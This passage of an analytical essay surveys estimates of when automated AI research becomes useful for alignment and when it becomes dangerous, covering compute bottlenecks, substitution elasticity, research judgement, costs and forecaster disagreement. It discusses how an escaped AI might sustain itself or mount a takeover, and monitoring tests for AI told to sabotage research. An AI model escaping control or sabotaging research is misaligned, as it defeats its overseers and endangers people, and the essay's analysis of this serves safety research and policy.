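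Forethought names limited computing power for experiments as one of two main obstacles. But as algorithms improve, each experiment needs less computation, so the same chips can run more experiments.

The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. A company can use better algorithms to shorten its training runs, but this leaves less of the efficiency gain for making the model more capable. For example, if software becomes 100 times as efficient, the company can use a tenfold gain to cut a three-month run to nine days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Retraining therefore slows an explosion but doesn't necessarily stop it.

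Retraining also makes the range harder to use. Forethought's calculations treat progress as smooth, but a company gets a new model only when a training run ends. If the range lasts four months and a run takes three, the company might train only one or two models in that time. If the step from one model to the next is larger than the range, the company could go from a model below the lower threshold to one above the upper threshold, with no model in between to use.

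A software explosion would also weaken one way governments hope to detect danger early. Many proposed rules depend on tracking chips or the computation used in training, and neither has to increase in this scenario. Forethought recommends monitoring companies' research progress and their most powerful internal models, and putting strong technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated.

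Developers can also choose to stay in this range longer. A company that has reached useful AI could stop making it more capable and use its computing power for safety research instead. If it acts alone, it gains only the time a less careful rival needs to catch up. Yudkowsky guesses that it would take two years before five others could destroy the world, and a company with a smaller lead would have even less time unless its rivals agreed to stop too.

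## Which assumptions make the estimates disagree?

Nobody has measured where either threshold lies. In the table below, "guessed" includes judgements that an author backs with arguments, and "set" means a company chose the value as a trigger for precautions. Some authors were not estimating either threshold, so for them the table gives the nearest milestone they named.

| Author and date | Unit | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Basis |
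|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2022 | Research skill | Can be below the best human experts | | Guessed |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Power to act | Can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI | The same level or lower | Guessed |
| Greenblatt, 2024–25 | Help with AI research | About the 10x AI | Soon after AI automates a whole AI company | Guessed |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Damage | | A substantial chance of over $10 billion | Guessed |
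| Carlsmith, 2025 | Skill at alignment research | Equal to top human experts | | Guessed |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Software speed-up | 25 (AI does all the research) | 3 (AI might survive an escape) | Guessed |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2025 | Staff the AI is worth | | Half of the software engineers and researchers | Guessed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Pace of AI progress | | 5 times that of 2024 | Set |
| METR, 2025 | 50 percent time horizon | | Above 20 hours | Guessed, using measured horizons |
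| Kwa, 2026 | Output of AI research | 300 to 3,000 times as high | | Modelled |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 80 percent time horizon | 1 working year (automated coder) | | Guessed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pace of AI progress | | Twice the pace without AI | Set |
| Cotra, 2026 | Dependence on people | | Can survive without any (extinction only) | Guessed |

Only three rows have an entry in both columns. In Greenblatt's estimate, AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. *AI 2027* reverses that order, and Yudkowsky thinks any AI that is useful in his sense is already dangerous.

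### Differences of definition

Some of these authors would disagree even if they had a complete record of what an AI could do. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up don't contradict each other, because each company is only stating when it will act. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky also use different standards for usefulness. Cotra's test for full automation of AI research is looser than Greenblatt's, so she would say it had been achieved earlier than he would, even if they had forecast the same progress.

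"Recursive self-improvement" is an especially confusing term. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any process in which capable models help build better ones. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. One person can therefore say it has begun and another say it is years away without disagreeing about any fact.

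Runaway progress is also possible without full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI that takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. In this model, progress can still accelerate without end if the remaining human share shrinks fast enough and the AI also becomes cheaper to run.

Disagreements about facts are different, because evidence could in principle settle them. The most studied one is about computing power.

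### How far computing power limits research

A company can use AI to get vast amounts of research labour, but it can't quickly get more chips for experiments. How much the labour helps depends on how far it can replace computing power. Researchers with more time can design an experiment more carefully, or answer a question with a small model instead of a large one. To the extent that this works, labour and computing power are substitutes. If every promising idea still needs a large test run, they are complements, and extra researchers just have to wait for chips.

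Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. A standard formula for research effort is

effort = (w × labour^r + (1 − w) × computing power^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on labour, and both inputs start at 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the one Greenblatt used in 2026, with w at 0.55. The next table uses his weight, holds computing power fixed, and shows the company's research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

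| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can speed up software progress. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.2 times the original speed, and ten times the labour achieves most of that gain. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, as Greenblatt now assumes, unlimited labour would make overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. Progress would then reach Anthropic's threshold of a doubling only if the company also added computing power faster than usual.

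The highest and lowest values of σ in the table both come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so Whitfill and Wu could check how far the companies shifted towards it. Their basic version gives a σ of 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at least possible.

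Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the best models grow, an experiment at close to full size needs more computation, so cheaper chips don't necessarily mean more experiments. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

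The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they in effect assumed that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

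The two versions also reflect a disagreement about how better algorithms affect experiments. Forethought argues that they reduce the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, companies use better algorithms to build stronger models, so full-size experiments grow as fast as the algorithms improve and the gain disappears. Small experiments could avoid this problem if their results carry over to large models. A fixed reduction in experiment size wouldn't remove the limit set by compute, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments might.

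Other researchers choose values in between. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets σ at 1 for research in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 percent of spending on research and development. Ten times the labour would then produce five times the effort. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the median corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That study is about how researchers' contributions combine in teams, not how labour combines with chips, so it is only indirect evidence about AI companies.

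METR's findings at Anthropic are some evidence against a ceiling as low as 2.2. METR's central estimate is that AI alone has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.8. If σ were 0.5, that speedup would require unlimited labour, and Anthropic's AI supplies far less than that. But the low end of METR's range is a factor of only 1.24, which would require less than twice the labour, so a σ of 0.5 remains possible.

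Calculations that don't depend on σ are still sensitive to how fast algorithms are assumed to become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, which gives a required productivity gain of 15 percent per index point. The estimates they review range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, though not all cover the same parts of development. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and their other figures stayed the same, the required gain would fall to about 7 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent, so their conclusion would reverse.

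Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining explosion in 49 percent of simulations, and the result again depends most on how fast efficiency grows. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The only computing power included is the chips that run the AI researchers, so the 49 percent doesn't account for any shortage of computing power for experiments or training.

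The more computing power limits AI research, the more capable AI must be to produce a given speed-up, so every threshold stated as a speed-up of AI progress rises. The threshold for danger from runaway research also rises, but the threshold for danger from hacking or helping to design a weapon does not change. The lower threshold rises too if safety research needs large experiments. It may rise less than the threshold for runaway research, since the agents Chen and colleagues tested needed only half an hour on one chip for each attempt.

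### Whether research judgement follows coding

An AI that writes excellent code may still choose poor experiments. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. In their model, AI makes real contributions to research but cannot take over the rest, and a burst of progress ends once the problems within AI's reach are solved.

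METR looked for this limit in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made 82 improvements, for a 33-fold speed-up. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of skilled work, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. AI agents had contributed little. These findings fit the view that choosing ideas is the scarce skill, although the agents started from a version that people had already improved many times, with few easy gains left.

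Jones calculates how much the tasks left to people limit research progress. In his example, machines account for a third of research spending and half of the tasks, and the tasks are strong complements. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI became infinitely good at half of those tasks, while microscopes and other equipment did the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speed-up, which would require AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that people still do, however good it is at the tasks machines already do.

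| Share of people's tasks that infinitely capable AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25 percent | 4 |
| 90 percent | 225 |

Jones supports his assumption of strong complements with an example from economics, his own field. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up by nearly as much. But he also thinks that a superintelligence could greatly speed up progress in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research is partly thinking work too, which is why the dispute about experiments matters so much.

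If judgement lags far behind coding, AI must be far more capable than the automated coder before it can do alignment research on its own. Runaway research would also require a more capable AI, but the capability needed for dangerous hacking would hardly change, because hacking depends more on coding. Slow progress in judgement therefore makes it less likely that AI will become useful before it becomes dangerous. If judgement improves soon after coding does, AI becomes useful for research sooner, but people may have little time to use it before much stronger systems arrive.

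### Mistakes and running costs

A job with 20 essential steps succeeds only 36 percent of the time if the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 98 percent of the time. Estimates based on AI working unsupervised therefore tend to require much more capability than estimates based on people checking each stage.

Supervision can lower the capability an AI needs to be useful. An escaped AI has no supervision, so the capability it needs for a long takeover attempt rises with the reliability the attempt requires. A single break-in requires less reliability because an attacker can often try again. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success, but AI agents' repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent.

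Lower running costs reduce both thresholds because many copies of an AI can make up for some lack of skill, but probably only up to a point. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. With a fixed stock of chips, AI that can do more tasks has less computing power for each. Jones shows that replacing every researcher with AI that is only just worth its cost doesn't speed up research at all on the same budget.

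Greenblatt's comparison assumes a company can spend as much on AI as on salaries, and companies may still have been spending less than that in 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from about $150 in July to roughly $600 in late August. METR valued skilled work on the NanoGPT contest at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's researchers probably cost more. The gains companies saw that summer may therefore be smaller than those the same models could produce at Greenblatt's full budget.

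High running costs are a greater obstacle for an escaped AI than for its developer, which already has the chips. An AI that is expensive to run could therefore be useful inside a company well before it could escape and keep itself running.

### How strongly institutions resist

Resistance has the most direct effect on the gap between the thresholds. If companies and governments detect hostile AI early and act together, the AI needs more capability to cause a catastrophe, but about the same capability to do useful research. General opposition to AI, such as protests against data centres, can delay AI but doesn't make a given AI any less able to do harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

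The small survey of AI experts and superforecasters by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people disagree more about how rapid AI progress would affect the world than about whether it will happen. METR (2025) asked both groups how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

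| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration if the condition about month-long projects was met, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. Evidence that AI could beat people at day-long research tasks would have changed the estimates little, since many forecasters already expected AI to do this by 2027. The groups agreed less about what would follow if a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

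The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and unprecedented rises or falls in the world's energy use. Superforecasters explained their low figures by citing physical and technical barriers, and they expected people to intervene. But part of the gap between them and the experts may come from different definitions, because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The experts were not representative of the field, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

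### Why the same evidence fits rival views

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a private workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how AI would automate its own research:

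- AI takes over more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes whatever had been holding it back.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement contributes too little to the next, and progress levels off.
- AI takes over only some activities, such as coding, and the rest limit the overall pace.
- AI takes over existing activities, but people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

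Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to superintelligence or slower progress that levels off below human ability in some important areas. Each side could explain away evidence for the other. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the slower-progress side saw a lack of general intelligence, while the rapid-progress side saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI automated more research tasks, the rapid-progress side expected this to speed up the automation of the rest, while the slower-progress side thought these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled can be interpreted in the same two ways.

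Workshop participants also disagreed about whether AI that automates AI research would be powerful in other fields. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected AI to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, the upper threshold could lie well above the full automation of AI research, and society would have time to respond. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for it now.

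### What companies could measure

Better data from inside AI companies could settle some of these disputes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing how far labour can replace computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

In March 2026, GovAI researchers proposed 14 measures in all. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and reveal little about the effects of automation. Several of their measures bear directly on the assumptions above:

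| Assumption | Relevant measures |
|---|---|
| Computing power | How companies divide computing power between research activities; how fast algorithms become more efficient |
| Judgement | How well AI chooses research ideas; how much companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions |
| Reliability | How many defects AI-generated work contains at each level of human review |
| Cost | The share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff |
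| Resistance inside the company | How often monitoring catches an AI that testers have told to sabotage research |

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI helps safety researchers with how much it helps other teams, using staff surveys or tests on both kinds of research. This comparison comes closest to providing the information that the plan for automated alignment research requires. Companies may not want to publish some of the data, so the proposal includes confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

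Each measure has weaknesses. The share of spending on computing power could rise because a company is training larger models, even if AI isn't replacing its staff. Tests of monitoring show whether a company would catch sabotage, but not whether its AI would attempt any without being told to. All 14 measures also concern AI companies' own research, so they can't show how well governments and other institutions would cope with a hostile AI, the question on which the experts and superforecasters disagreed most.
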